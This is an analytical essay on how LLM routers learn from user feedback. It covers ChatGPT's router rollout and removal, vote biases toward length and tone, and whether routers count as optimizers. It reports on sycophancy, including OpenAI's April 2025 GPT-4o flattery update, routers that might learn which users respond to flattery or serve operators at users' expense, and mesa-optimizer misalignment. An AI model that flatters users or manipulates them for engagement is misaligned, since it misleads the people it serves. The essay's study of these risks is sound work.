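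Rewording a prompt changed OrcaRouter's choice of model 16.7% of the time. This could be a problem for a router that learns from users' behaviour, because if a user rephrases a question and likes the second answer, the operator can't tell whether the new wording or the new model helped. When two models were nearly tied, picking the one with the better average in training cut the rate of changes to 2.4% but lowered the score by 0.86 points on RouterArena's scale.

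### Learning from an old router's logs

An operator can avoid experimenting on users by learning from an earlier router's logs, after correcting for how that router assigned prompts. In this invented example, it sent 90 of 100 easy prompts to the small model and 90 of 100 hard ones to the large model:

| Model | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Success rate in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% of 90 correct | 30% of 10 correct | 84% |
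| Large | 95% of 10 correct | 70% of 90 correct | 72.5% |

The large model is better on both kinds of prompt, but the small one looks better in the logs. A statistician can correct this by dividing each result by the chance that the old router would pick that model for that kind of prompt. A large-model result on an easy prompt then counts as ten results, because the router sent only a tenth of easy prompts to the large model. The corrected success rates are 60% for the small model and 82.5% for the large one.

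Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, combine this correction with a prediction of how each model would have done. They estimate the value of model $t$ on prompt $x$ as

$$\hat Y_x(t) = \hat r_t(x) + \frac{\mathbb{1}[t\text{ was chosen}]}{\hat p(t\mid x)}\,\bigl(y - \hat r_t(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat r_t(x)$ is the predicted value, $y$ is the recorded one (quality minus lambda times cost), and $\hat p(t \mid x)$ is the estimated chance that the old router would choose model $t$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true chance is $p$ and the true value is $q$. Averaged over many similar prompts, the estimate comes to

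$$\hat r + \frac{p}{\hat p}\,(q - \hat r)$$

This equals $q$ if either the prediction is right ($\hat r = q$) or the estimated chance is right ($\hat p = p$), which is why the method is called doubly robust.

Tsiourvas and colleagues then train a router to minimize regret, the value lost by not choosing the best model. They report that it beat earlier methods on two public benchmarks. Such benchmarks normally record every model's result, so the researchers presumably simulated the logs as well.

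The correction depends on three assumptions that a live service can easily violate. One is that the old router gave every model some chance of being chosen for every kind of prompt. After training, BARP always picks its top model, and so does OrcaRouter when its operator turns learning off. If such a router never sends tax questions to the large model, reweighting its logs cannot recover how well that model would have answered them.

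The logs must also contain everything that influenced both the choice of model and the outcome. This is doubtful when users choose the model themselves. An upcoming exam may lead a student both to pick the reasoning model and to judge its answer more strictly, but the prompt may not mention the exam. The remaining assumption is that the outcome of one prompt doesn't depend on which models answered the others. This probably fails within a single conversation, since a poor first answer can make a user impatient with the second.

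### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI tried learning from behaviour on a far larger scale. In August 2025 it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. In its system card, OpenAI says the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included when users switched models, how often people preferred an answer, and measured correctness.

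The training target therefore combined user behaviour with other kinds of label. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the weights of the three signals, and the word "including" means it may have used others it didn't name.

When a user reads the fast model's answer and then selects the reasoning model, the user has apparently corrected the router, and the switch can serve as a training label. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that most users don't know that models with different abilities exist. People who switch are probably better informed than the rest and may ask different questions, so a router trained on their corrections might serve the others badly.

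Within about a week of the launch, *Fortune* published an article titled *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of free users who used reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. These figures show that the router greatly changed which models people used, but not whether people got better answers or thought the answers were worth the wait.

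On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for users of the free plan and of Go, the cheapest subscription. These users now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking. OpenAI said in its release notes that it did this "to maximize choice", which isn't very convincing, because adding an off switch would have given people more choice than removing the router. OpenAI told WIRED that, based on user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that the router might return once the technology improved.

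The Decoder summarizes another explanation, which WIRED got from one unnamed source. The source said the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Another possible reason is cost, which is the one Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* gives. The Decoder also notes that the router was sending more prompts to expensive models. Impatient users and high costs would both have been reasons to remove the router, so we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

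### What the router learned from and how OpenAI judged it

The report about daily active users, even if accurate, describes how OpenAI judged the router. It isn't evidence that OpenAI trained the router to maximize daily use, which isn't among the three signals in the system card. If anything, the report suggests that OpenAI didn't, because a router that had learned to maximize daily use would have avoided the reasoning model wherever waiting drove people away.

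Learning this would have been hard, though. If someone asks ChatGPT twelve questions on Monday and stays away on Tuesday, it is difficult to tell which answer, if any, was responsible. So operators have a good reason to train on signals that arrive quickly, even when they care about slower ones.

Quick signals can fail to capture how waiting affects users. If people compare two finished answers, the slower one isn't penalized for taking two minutes. A correctness check doesn't penalize the delay either, and a user who gives up halfway may leave no rating. The router could therefore have done well on the signals OpenAI named while fewer people came back. This is only one possible explanation, since OpenAI hasn't published the router's results on those signals. Arena addressed the same problem in Max by making speed part of the target.

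OpenAI later responded to users' impatience without a router. In January 2026 it shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2, explaining that "we observed users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut in February. OpenAI described these changes as part of continuing experiments to balance quality against speed, but it didn't report in its notes how much the cuts reduced quality.

An operator could also use a router to increase its income, by saving its best models for people who are likely to pay or for questions that are likely to lead to a purchase. Users would have trouble noticing. ChatGPT's history offers only weak evidence of this. The router gave free users more access to expensive models, although that could have been a way to interest them in a subscription. OpenAI began testing advertisements on the free and Go plans in February 2026, two months after removing the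 router from both. It promised that ChatGPT would generate answers independently of advertising, but didn't mention the choice of model. By then, however, ChatGPT no longer switched those users to a reasoning model automatically.

### How ChatGPT chooses a model now

Plus and Pro subscribers lost automatic switching to reasoning on 14 September 2026, and OpenAI's note gives no reason. By late 2026, most users had to choose for themselves:

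| Plan | Does ChatGPT add reasoning automatically? |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | No, but users can select Think |
| Plus and Pro | No, but users can select a thinking level |
| Business | Yes, and a setting controls it |
| Enterprise and Edu | No, except in workspaces set up for specialized medical routing |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Think gives free and Go users more reasoning from the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rather than switching them to a stronger one. OpenAI also says that typing "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level on Plus and Pro, though in 2025 such a request was one of the signals the router used. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

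OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* says that automatic reasoning may use up Business customers' reasoning allowance even while the fast setting is selected. *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* says that older models may still route some requests automatically for safety or personal finance features.

OpenAI had planned from the beginning to merge the fast model and the reasoning model into one. GPT-6, which arrived in ChatGPT in October 2026, is a step towards this because it can begin an answer while it is still reasoning. That shortens the wait that reportedly drove people away.

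### When a router changes its users

A router that learns from its users can also change what they ask. Suppose a service gets 60 easy prompts and 40 hard ones in its first month. The router sends them all to a small model that satisfies 90% of users with easy prompts and 30% with hard ones. Each month, users stop sending half of the remaining hard prompts.

| Month | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Satisfied users | Satisfaction rate |
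|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 66 | 66% |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 75% |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | 57 | 81% |

The satisfaction rate rises by 15 percentage points although no answer has improved and fewer people are satisfied. The router also receives fewer and fewer hard prompts, so it is unlikely to learn that a larger model would have handled them well.

The methods described above don't account for how an answer affects what a user asks later. BARP's objective averages over a fixed mix of prompts, and Tsiourvas and colleagues assume that the choice of model for one prompt doesn't affect the outcomes for other prompts. Exploration can show that the large model does better on a hard prompt today, but not that a good answer today would lead the same person to ask another hard question next week.

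A count of active users would have revealed the problem in the example, because total traffic fell from 100 prompts to 70. So a company has a legitimate reason to watch daily use alongside its ratings. But if it rewarded the router for the number of prompts, a model that took three attempts to answer a question would look better than one that took one.

Defaults can also shape the behaviour that is used to justify them. In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default for new health-data connections so that ChatGPT normally uses the data without asking each time. It explained that more than 70% of users of the health feature had already chosen this setting. Many people will now have it because they never changed the default, so their behaviour will be weaker evidence of what they want. Similarly, free ChatGPT users who always get a fast answer may come to expect one, and a router trained on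 their behaviour could end up optimized for that habit rather than for a considered preference.

None of this requires a router trained to change people. BARP and OrcaRouter receive a reward for one prompt at a time, so training doesn't reward them for making the next prompt easier to satisfy. If the operator rewarded a whole week of use instead, a choice that altered the user's expectations could raise the reward from later prompts. Even with per-prompt rewards, an operator that tests several routers and keeps the one with the most returning users may select one that makes people more dependent on the service.

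A router only selects models, so the most it can do to flatter a user is send them more often to whichever model in the pool already flatters most. This can do little harm if the models are similar, but if they differ a lot and the router knows who is asking, it could learn which users respond to flattery and choose accordingly.

An operator can measure these loops by randomly assigning people to routers and keeping them there for months. Randomizing single prompts would expose each person to both routers and mix the effects on their habits. The removal of ChatGPT's router offers a cruder test. If free users had learned from the router when reasoning is worth the wait, more than 1% of them should have kept selecting Thinking by hand in 2026. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the share who did.

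## Whether the answers people prefer are the better answers

When someone asks for a bedtime story, the version they prefer is usually the better one. The dispute is about prompts where people can like an answer that is wrong or bad for them, such as a medical question or a request for feedback on a business plan. Supporters of using votes say that votes track quality closely enough to train a router, because voters catch many mistakes and a large number of votes evens out the ones they miss. Chatbot Arena's developers found early on that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Critics reply that votes also reward length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user, so a router trained on votes will favour models whose answers have those traits.

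As with a judge's scores, more votes cancel out random mistakes but not systematic ones. Suppose one model answers a factual question correctly and another gets it wrong. If each voter has a 60% chance of choosing the correct answer, the majority of 25 voters will be right about 85% of the time, and a larger group would be right more often. If the wrong answer is appealing enough that each voter has only a 40% chance of choosing the correct one, the majority will be wrong about 85% of the time, and a larger group would be wrong more often.

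### Vote-trained routers on exam questions

Critics can point to RouteLLM's results on MMLU and GSM8K, two exams with known answers. Ong and colleagues tested four routers trained on votes alone, then tested them again after adding labels from an answer key for MMLU and from GPT-4's verdicts for GSM8K. The table gives the average share of the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 that each router recovered.

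| Router | MMLU, votes only | MMLU, votes and answer key | GSM8K, votes only | GSM8K, votes and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| BERT | 0.502 | 0.572 | 0.438 | 0.531 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.499 | 0.600 | 0.461 | 0.622 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.524 | 0.597 | 0.475 | 0.565 |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0.473 | 0.603 | 0.475 | 0.568 |

Trained on preference votes alone, the routers did about as well as random routing on MMLU and worse than random routing on GSM8K. Adding about 1,500 labels from the answer key raised all four well above random routing on MMLU. The gain in correct answers is modest, since GPT-4 scores 81% on MMLU and Mixtral about 69%, so recovering another tenth of the gap adds roughly 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

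Ong and colleagues think the cause was a mismatch between the exam questions and the Arena data, rather than the votes themselves. To check, they calculated how similar each benchmark was to the Arena prompts. MT Bench scored 0.61, GSM8K 0.49 and MMLU 0.48. The extra exam questions raised MMLU's score to 0.57. Their explanation is reasonable, since few people type multiple-choice exam questions into a chatbot.

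However, the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar prompts from the effect of bad votes. The 1,500 extra questions came from MMLU's own validation set, so the prompts became more familiar and the labels more accurate at the same time. The new labels were also based on comparisons of exactly the two models under test. Any of these changes could have produced the improvement.

The GSM8K results are also some evidence against the unfamiliar-prompts explanation. A router that has learned nothing relevant to a kind of question should score near 0.5, the level of chance. All four routers scored below that by more than the margin of error, so they must have learned something that made their routing worse than chance. Perhaps voters prefer a friendly explanation of a maths problem to a correct one. Or perhaps the routers learned a rule that works for ordinary chat, such as sending long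 prompts to the stronger model, but fails on school maths. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

### Vote-trained routers on LiveBench

Supporters of votes have a better result from *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. Its team tested routers trained only on Arena votes on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objective answers in areas such as maths, coding and reasoning. For this test the routers chose from a smaller pool. These are the scores of the routers and of some of the 14 single models:

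| System | LiveBench score |
|---|---|
| Router, 7 billion parameters | 59.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 59.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 59.0 |
| Router, 1.5 billion | 58.4 |
| Router, 3 billion | 57.8 |
| Router, 0.5 billion | 57.0 |
| Router, 135 million | 56.2 |
| Router, 360 million | 54.9 |
| Athene-v2-chat | 53.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o (November 2024) | 49.4 |

The largest router beat the best single model on LiveBench by only 0.1 points, too little to distinguish it from always using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five smaller routers scored below both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, although *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* claims that much smaller routers matched or exceeded the top models. The largest router had the highest score in only one of LiveBench's six categories, instruction following. An operator who knew in advance which single model was best in each category, and used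 it there, would have scored about 60.5.

Even so, the votes clearly carried information about correctness. Picking models from the pool at random would have scored about 46, and all six routers did much better. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* lists ChatGPT-4o among Arena's top models at the time, and it was probably the most popular model in this pool. If so, an operator who followed the overall leaderboard would have sent it every question and scored 49.4. The routers learned from the same kind of votes but avoided this mistake, presumably because people who ask maths or coding questions vote differently from people who want to chat.

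The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In RouteLLM's test, every router sends a fixed share of questions to GPT-4, so a router can't raise its score by favoring GPT-4 overall. Its score depends on picking out the exam questions that GPT-4 would answer correctly and Mixtral wouldn't. On LiveBench, a router can do well just by matching each subject to the models that are good at it. Routers trained on votes seem to be much better at matching models to subjects than at picking out individual questions. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* also had about twenty times as many votes to train on, which may explain some of the difference.

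### Length, formatting and a cheerful tone

Neither benchmark reveals why people voted as they did. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena tried to separate the style of an answer from its content. It added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\bigl(s_i - s_j + \gamma z\bigr)$$

In the new term, $z$ is the difference in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much that difference affects the vote. For length, LMSYS divided the difference in tokens by the total, so that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a big difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. It then rescaled the result. It treated headers, lists and bold text the same way.

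Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled length by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would get about 56% of the votes when the models are equally strong. That advantage would be worth about 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the 25 points by which the best vote-trained router of January 2025 led the best single model.

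With length and formatting removed, some models moved a long way on the leaderboard:

| Model | Rank on votes | Rank after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped most. Routers pick cheap models like these to save money, and votes make them look closer to the expensive models than the corrected scores do.

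The corrected ranking is not necessarily the true one. LMSYS points out that its analysis is observational and that length can go together with quality. A model that works through a problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right, so the correction would remove some of the credit it earned for quality. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials to settle this. Until someone does, the coefficient for length is better evidence that voters choose longer answers than that length is the reason.

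LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone in April 2025, using a Google model to sort answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These raw figures exaggerate the effect of tone, because models that write more positively may also be better in other ways. Once the formula accounted for the models, length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, about an eighth of the one for length. Emojis made almost no difference. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick still dropped in the ranking after the correction, while Claude 3.7 rose.

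Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, with 54% of the votes. Arena attributes this to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for an insult. So a preference for emotional answers isn't always a bias, because someone who asks for a roast has good reason to vote against a polite refusal.

### What a correction can reach

A company could apply the same correction when it trains a router. It would include the style term while fitting the votes and leave it out when choosing a model, so that no model gets credit for long answers. RouteLLM couldn't have done this, because Ong and colleagues discarded the answers before training. The formula in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* has no style term either.

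Arena continues to find new biases. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its ordinary chats into contests between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting those votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases. A router trained on the uncorrected votes could have learned to keep a conversation with one company's models even when another company's model had a better answer.

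These corrections work because it is easy to count words or record which answer was on the left. Correcting for false statements would require someone to check the answers, which would give the operator answer-key labels and make correcting the votes unnecessary. Correcting for agreement with the user falls between these in difficulty, since a language model can be asked to spot such agreement but may also favor answers that agree with the user.

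Arena no longer relies on votes alone to rank agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Its agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, also uses signals such as file downloads and retries, but Arena had to fix problems with these too. Until the end of September, it measured how well models take correction by checking whether they fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit.

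### Flattery and confident mistakes

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. The evidence that people reward sycophancy is less extensive than the evidence on length. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. It also cites findings that sycophantic models mislead novices, make users overconfident and encourage dependence. People may well say they don't want sycophancy if asked directly, since another study cited in the paper found that truthfulness is what they most often demand of AI.

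In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. They report a "concerning bias" in how the raters treated answers with factual errors. Their experiment is closer to the routing question than most, because the raters had to choose between answers with different faults, as Arena's visitors often do.

Yang and colleagues' own results complicate the critics' case. Yang and colleagues tested the common assumption that models become sycophantic because developers train them on people's preferences between answers. They used three families of small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it repeats the user's opinions on politics and philosophy, and whether it flatters people who ask for personal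 advice.

Before preference training began, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be afterward. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. If people strongly preferred flattery, preference training should have raised sycophancy more often.

The preference data leaned towards flattery. Yang and colleagues found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and used it to score the training examples. In all three model families, the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones, which gives the critics some support. But strengthening the pattern in one of the models, OLMo 3, barely made its answers more sycophantic, so the score may be a weak measure there. Some of the preferences may also not be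 human, since developers of open models often have a language model choose between answers.

If voters reward sycophancy, a router trained on their votes could send people to the most sycophantic model in the pool, even if votes played no part in making the models sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback misleading a company involves a model rather than a router. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

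OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it trained the update. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says the model's memory of past conversations may have contributed in some cases. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so they may be only part of the cause.

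Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the experts' concerns and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

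In defense of votes, it seems fair to say that users also helped expose the problem, because OpenAI was watching their feedback in the days after the release. But users' later opinions differed from their first reactions, and OpenAI had acted on the first reactions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Arena's votes are also mostly quick reactions. In the data that LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes, about 70% of votes were the first of a visitor's session.

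A router doesn't change what its models write, so the GPT-4o episode can't show what a router would do. A router trained on the same ratings might have picked the flattering version if both versions were in its pool, but it couldn't have chosen that kind of flattery if only the old version were available.

### When a router would pick the more charming model

Voters' taste for charm works like a judge's bias that varies with the prompt, and adds a bonus to a model's quality on prompt $x$:

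$$v_m(x) = q_m(x) + w(x)\,t_m(x)$$

The quality $q_m(x)$ is what voters would reward if they judged well, $t_m(x)$ is how charming the model is on that prompt, and $w(x)$ is how much voters care about charm there. A router favours a model for its charm on the prompts where charm wins votes only if three conditions hold. The models must differ in charm, since otherwise the bonus cancels out, and voters must reward charm. It must also be possible to predict from the prompt when charm will win votes, because the prompt is the router's only input.

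In this invented example, a charming model and a plain one cost the same. The scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale.

| Prompt | Charming model's lead in quality | Bonus for charm | Its share of votes | Router's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | −1.0 | 0.1 | 29% | Plain |
| Feedback on the user's business plan | −0.4 | 0.8 | 60% | Charming |
| Recipe | 0.2 | 0.1 | 57% | Charming |

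The router chooses wrongly only on the business plan, where flattery could cost the user their savings. If it could predict quality but not which prompts earn a bonus for charm, it would add the average bonus of 0.33 to the charming model's score on every prompt. The plain model would then narrowly win the business plan, and all three choices would be right. A larger average bonus could still make the router choose the charming model every time, as a judge's fixed bonus can.

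An exam wouldn't reveal the mistake in the table, because exams consist of prompts like the maths problem, where an answer's charm matters little and the router chooses well. The LiveBench result is therefore good evidence about maths and coding but weak evidence about personal advice.

The evidence for the three conditions is uneven. How much models differ depends on the trait. The finished versions of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested abandoned a correct answer under pressure 43%, 46% and 68% of the time, so a router choosing among them could noticeably change how often users get a model that gives in. But all three repeated the user's opinions between 92% and 94% of the time, so a router could barely change how often that happens.

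The evidence that voters reward the trait is strong for length, fairly strong for a cheerful tone, and weaker for sycophancy. There are only hints that the third condition holds. A prompt like "Roast me" reveals what kind of answer will win the vote, and "Was I right to leave him?" might too. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* found that the winner depends heavily on the prompt, but didn't measure how much of this comes from quality and how much from style.

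No published study seems to have measured how sycophantic or accurate a vote-trained router's answers are on live traffic, though researchers have tested accuracy on benchmarks.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

Researchers could do a first check for sycophancy without collecting new votes. ELEPHANT, one of the benchmarks Yang and colleagues used, contains 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts by people whom readers of an online forum judged to be in the wrong. Researchers could give these prompts to the public version of *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* and measure how often the chosen models flatter the writer. They should compare that rate with the rate for a router that assigns models at random but uses each one as often as the trained router does. If the trained router's answers are more flattering, the cause must be how it matches models to prompts, since the overall mix of models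 is the same.

RouteLLM changed the prompts and the labels together, so a test of whether training on people's votes makes a router less accurate would have to change only the labels. Researchers could have the same models answer several thousand questions with known answers, then label every pair of answers twice, once by people's votes and once by the answer key. They would then train two identical routers, one on each set of labels, and compare their accuracy on new questions at the same cost.

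If the vote-trained router gets as many answers right as the one trained on answer-key labels, votes are good enough for questions of this kind, and Ong and colleagues were probably right to blame unfamiliar prompts. If it gets fewer right, the votes might be biased or just noisy. Researchers could help distinguish bias from noise by training a third router on answer-key labels with random errors added until they are wrong as often as the votes. If this router does better than the vote-trained one, voters' mistakes must follow a pattern that the vote-trained router has learned. A fourth router, trained on votes corrected for length and formatting, would show how much of that pattern is due to style.

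The experiment looks feasible. Ten votes on each of 1,500 questions would total 15,000 votes, and Arena's visitors cast more than half that number in nine days when *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* tested its routers. The voters must not see the answer key, and ideally they would have a reason to ask the question, because a visitor who doesn't care about the answer has little reason to check it.

Researchers could also start with the 140,000 conversations LMArena has released. Liu (2026) has already used a set of that size to analyse why models win votes. Researchers could pick out the factual prompts, look up the answers, and count how often visitors chose a wrong answer over a correct one. If this happened in 20% of cases, spread across all kinds of prompt, a router could average out the mistakes. If the mistakes were concentrated in, say, medical questions, where most voters had picked the wrong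 answer, a router trained on those votes would send medical questions to the wrong model, and more votes of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

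## Whether a router is an optimizer in its own right

A company that has tested every model in its pool and then puts a router in front of them has to decide whether to test the router too. A skeptic would say the router hardly needs its own tests, because it is a classifier that sorts prompts among models that others have already trained and tested. It can't give an answer that none of those models would give, and its objective is a one-line formula that anyone can read.

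Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, makes part of this argument exact. If model $m$ answers prompt $i$ correctly with probability $p_{im}$, and a router picks that model with probability $\pi_i(m)$ before seeing any answer, the router's chance of success is

$$q_i = \sum_m \pi_i(m)\,p_{im} \le \max_m p_{im}$$

A weighted average lies between its smallest and largest terms, so on any single prompt the router does no worse than the worst model in the pool and no better than the best. The same limits apply to any other property of an answer, such as the chance that it cites a source that doesn't exist.

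Supporters of separate scrutiny can accept all of this and point out that the guarantee covers one prompt at a time. Over a mix of prompts, a router can do worse than every model it chooses from. These invented figures show how often answers contain a made-up source, with equal numbers of law and medical questions:

| System | Law | Medicine | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 2% | 6% |
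| Model B | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Random router | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Router trained on votes that reward impressive citations | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Router trained on checked citations | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If the company allows models to make up sources at most 7% of the time, both models pass, but users of the vote-trained router still get made-up sources 10% of the time. Testing the models by subject would have revealed the two bad cells in the table, but not that the router would tend to route prompts into them. The random router adds no risk, so the extra risk comes entirely from how a router matches prompts to models.

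A router can also serve its operator at the users' expense. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses a game between a provider, which has a standard model and a reasoning model, and a user, who can ask again or give up. The provider wants to keep its costs down, while the user wants a useful answer soon. When they rank the two models differently, the cheapest routes for the provider aren't the ones the user would prefer. Under some conditions, the provider gains by deliberately slowing its models down. This result is theoretical and isn't evidence that any company does so, but testing either model alone would not reveal the problem.

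The supporters seem right that somebody has to test the choice. Whether the router is also an optimizer is a separate question that depends on what "optimizer" means.

### What counts as an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the usual definition of an optimizer in AI alignment. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the finished classifier generally isn't an optimizer either, because it doesn't search for anything.

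Training can also produce a network that does search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process the base optimizer. They worry that, because training selects a network by its behaviour, the network's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

A router that scores 34 models and picks the highest fits the definition of an optimizer, because it searches 34 options using an explicit objective. But the designers wrote this search, and training supplied only the scores. Hubinger and colleagues call this arrangement "hard-coded optimization" and suggest that it makes a network less likely to develop a search of its own. They add that a learned objective can still go wrong on inputs unlike the training data. In their example, every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent may have learned to look for doors or for red things,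 and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. Similarly, if the long prompts in a router's training data were all about maths, its scores could depend on either length or subject, and it might send a long prompt about something else to the maths model.

Some routers don't search even in this weak sense. The routers that Garg and Sagtani trained to predict the smallest adequate model output a label directly, as an image classifier outputs "cat". Hubinger and colleagues insist that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A router that scores every model would therefore count as an optimizer and one that outputs a label directly would not, even if both made exactly the same choices. Users would get the same answers from both, so a company can't use this distinction to decide how much testing its router needs.

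A hidden search inside the part of a router that predicts scores seems unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model that stores a separate output for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, and a router that looks up similar prompts and averages their scores is only slightly more complex. A fine-tuned language model with 7 billion parameters might be large enough to contain a search, but training it to route prompts does little to favor one. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be useful in varied, branching problems such as chess, and they expect pressure to save computing time to make it less likely to develop. Routing is one quick choice from a short list. Hubinger and colleagues also admit that it would be hard to establish whether any given network is a mesa-optimizer, so this is a judgement about likelihood.

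The training method matters too. A network trained to predict the objective is rewarded for accuracy, even where an inaccurate prediction would have led to a better decision. Tsiourvas and colleagues instead train their router to minimize regret, which rewards scores that lead to good choices whether or not the scores are accurate. This probably improves the choices, but an auditor can no longer read the scores as estimates of quality.

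### How far a short list can move the answers

The worry about optimizers grows with the pressure they apply. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a baseline can again measure this pressure, in units called nats. For a router, a natural baseline is an even mixture of the $K$ models in the pool, which gives answer $y$ the probability $\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_m p_m(y)$. This is at least $p_m(y)/K$ for every model, so

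$$\sum_y p_m(y)\,\log\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)} \le \log K$$

Choosing one of $K$ models can therefore move the answers by at most $\log K$ nats, and by less if the models often write similar answers.

For comparison, Gao and colleagues use the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the distance that results from picking the best of $n$ drafts. The distances in this table are calculated from the two formulas, and nobody has measured them on a real router.

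| System | Distance in nats |
|---|---|
| Router with 2 models | at most 0.69 |
| Router with 34 models | at most 3.53 |
| Best of 34 drafts | 2.56 |
| Best of 1,000 drafts | 5.91 |
| Best of 60,000 drafts | 10.00 |

A router with 34 models can optimize about as strongly as a system that picks the best of 92 drafts. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 drafts, so routers are at the low end of that range, which supports the skeptic.

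This comparison is rough, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning covers far more distance than picking the best draft does for a similar gain in score, and they warn against using the measure to compare different methods. The comparison also depends heavily on the baseline. If a company used to send everything to one model, a router may start giving answers that model would almost never have written, and then no limit applies. Companies get the same effect without a router when they replace the old model with a new one.

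### Noise alone disappoints

A short list also limits how much noise can mislead a router. Suppose each model's score on a prompt is its true quality plus a random error, with quality and error both normally distributed with the same variance, and the router picks the model with the highest score. The next table gives the router's calculated average gain over a random choice, in standard deviations of true quality.

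| Models in the pool | Predicted gain | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

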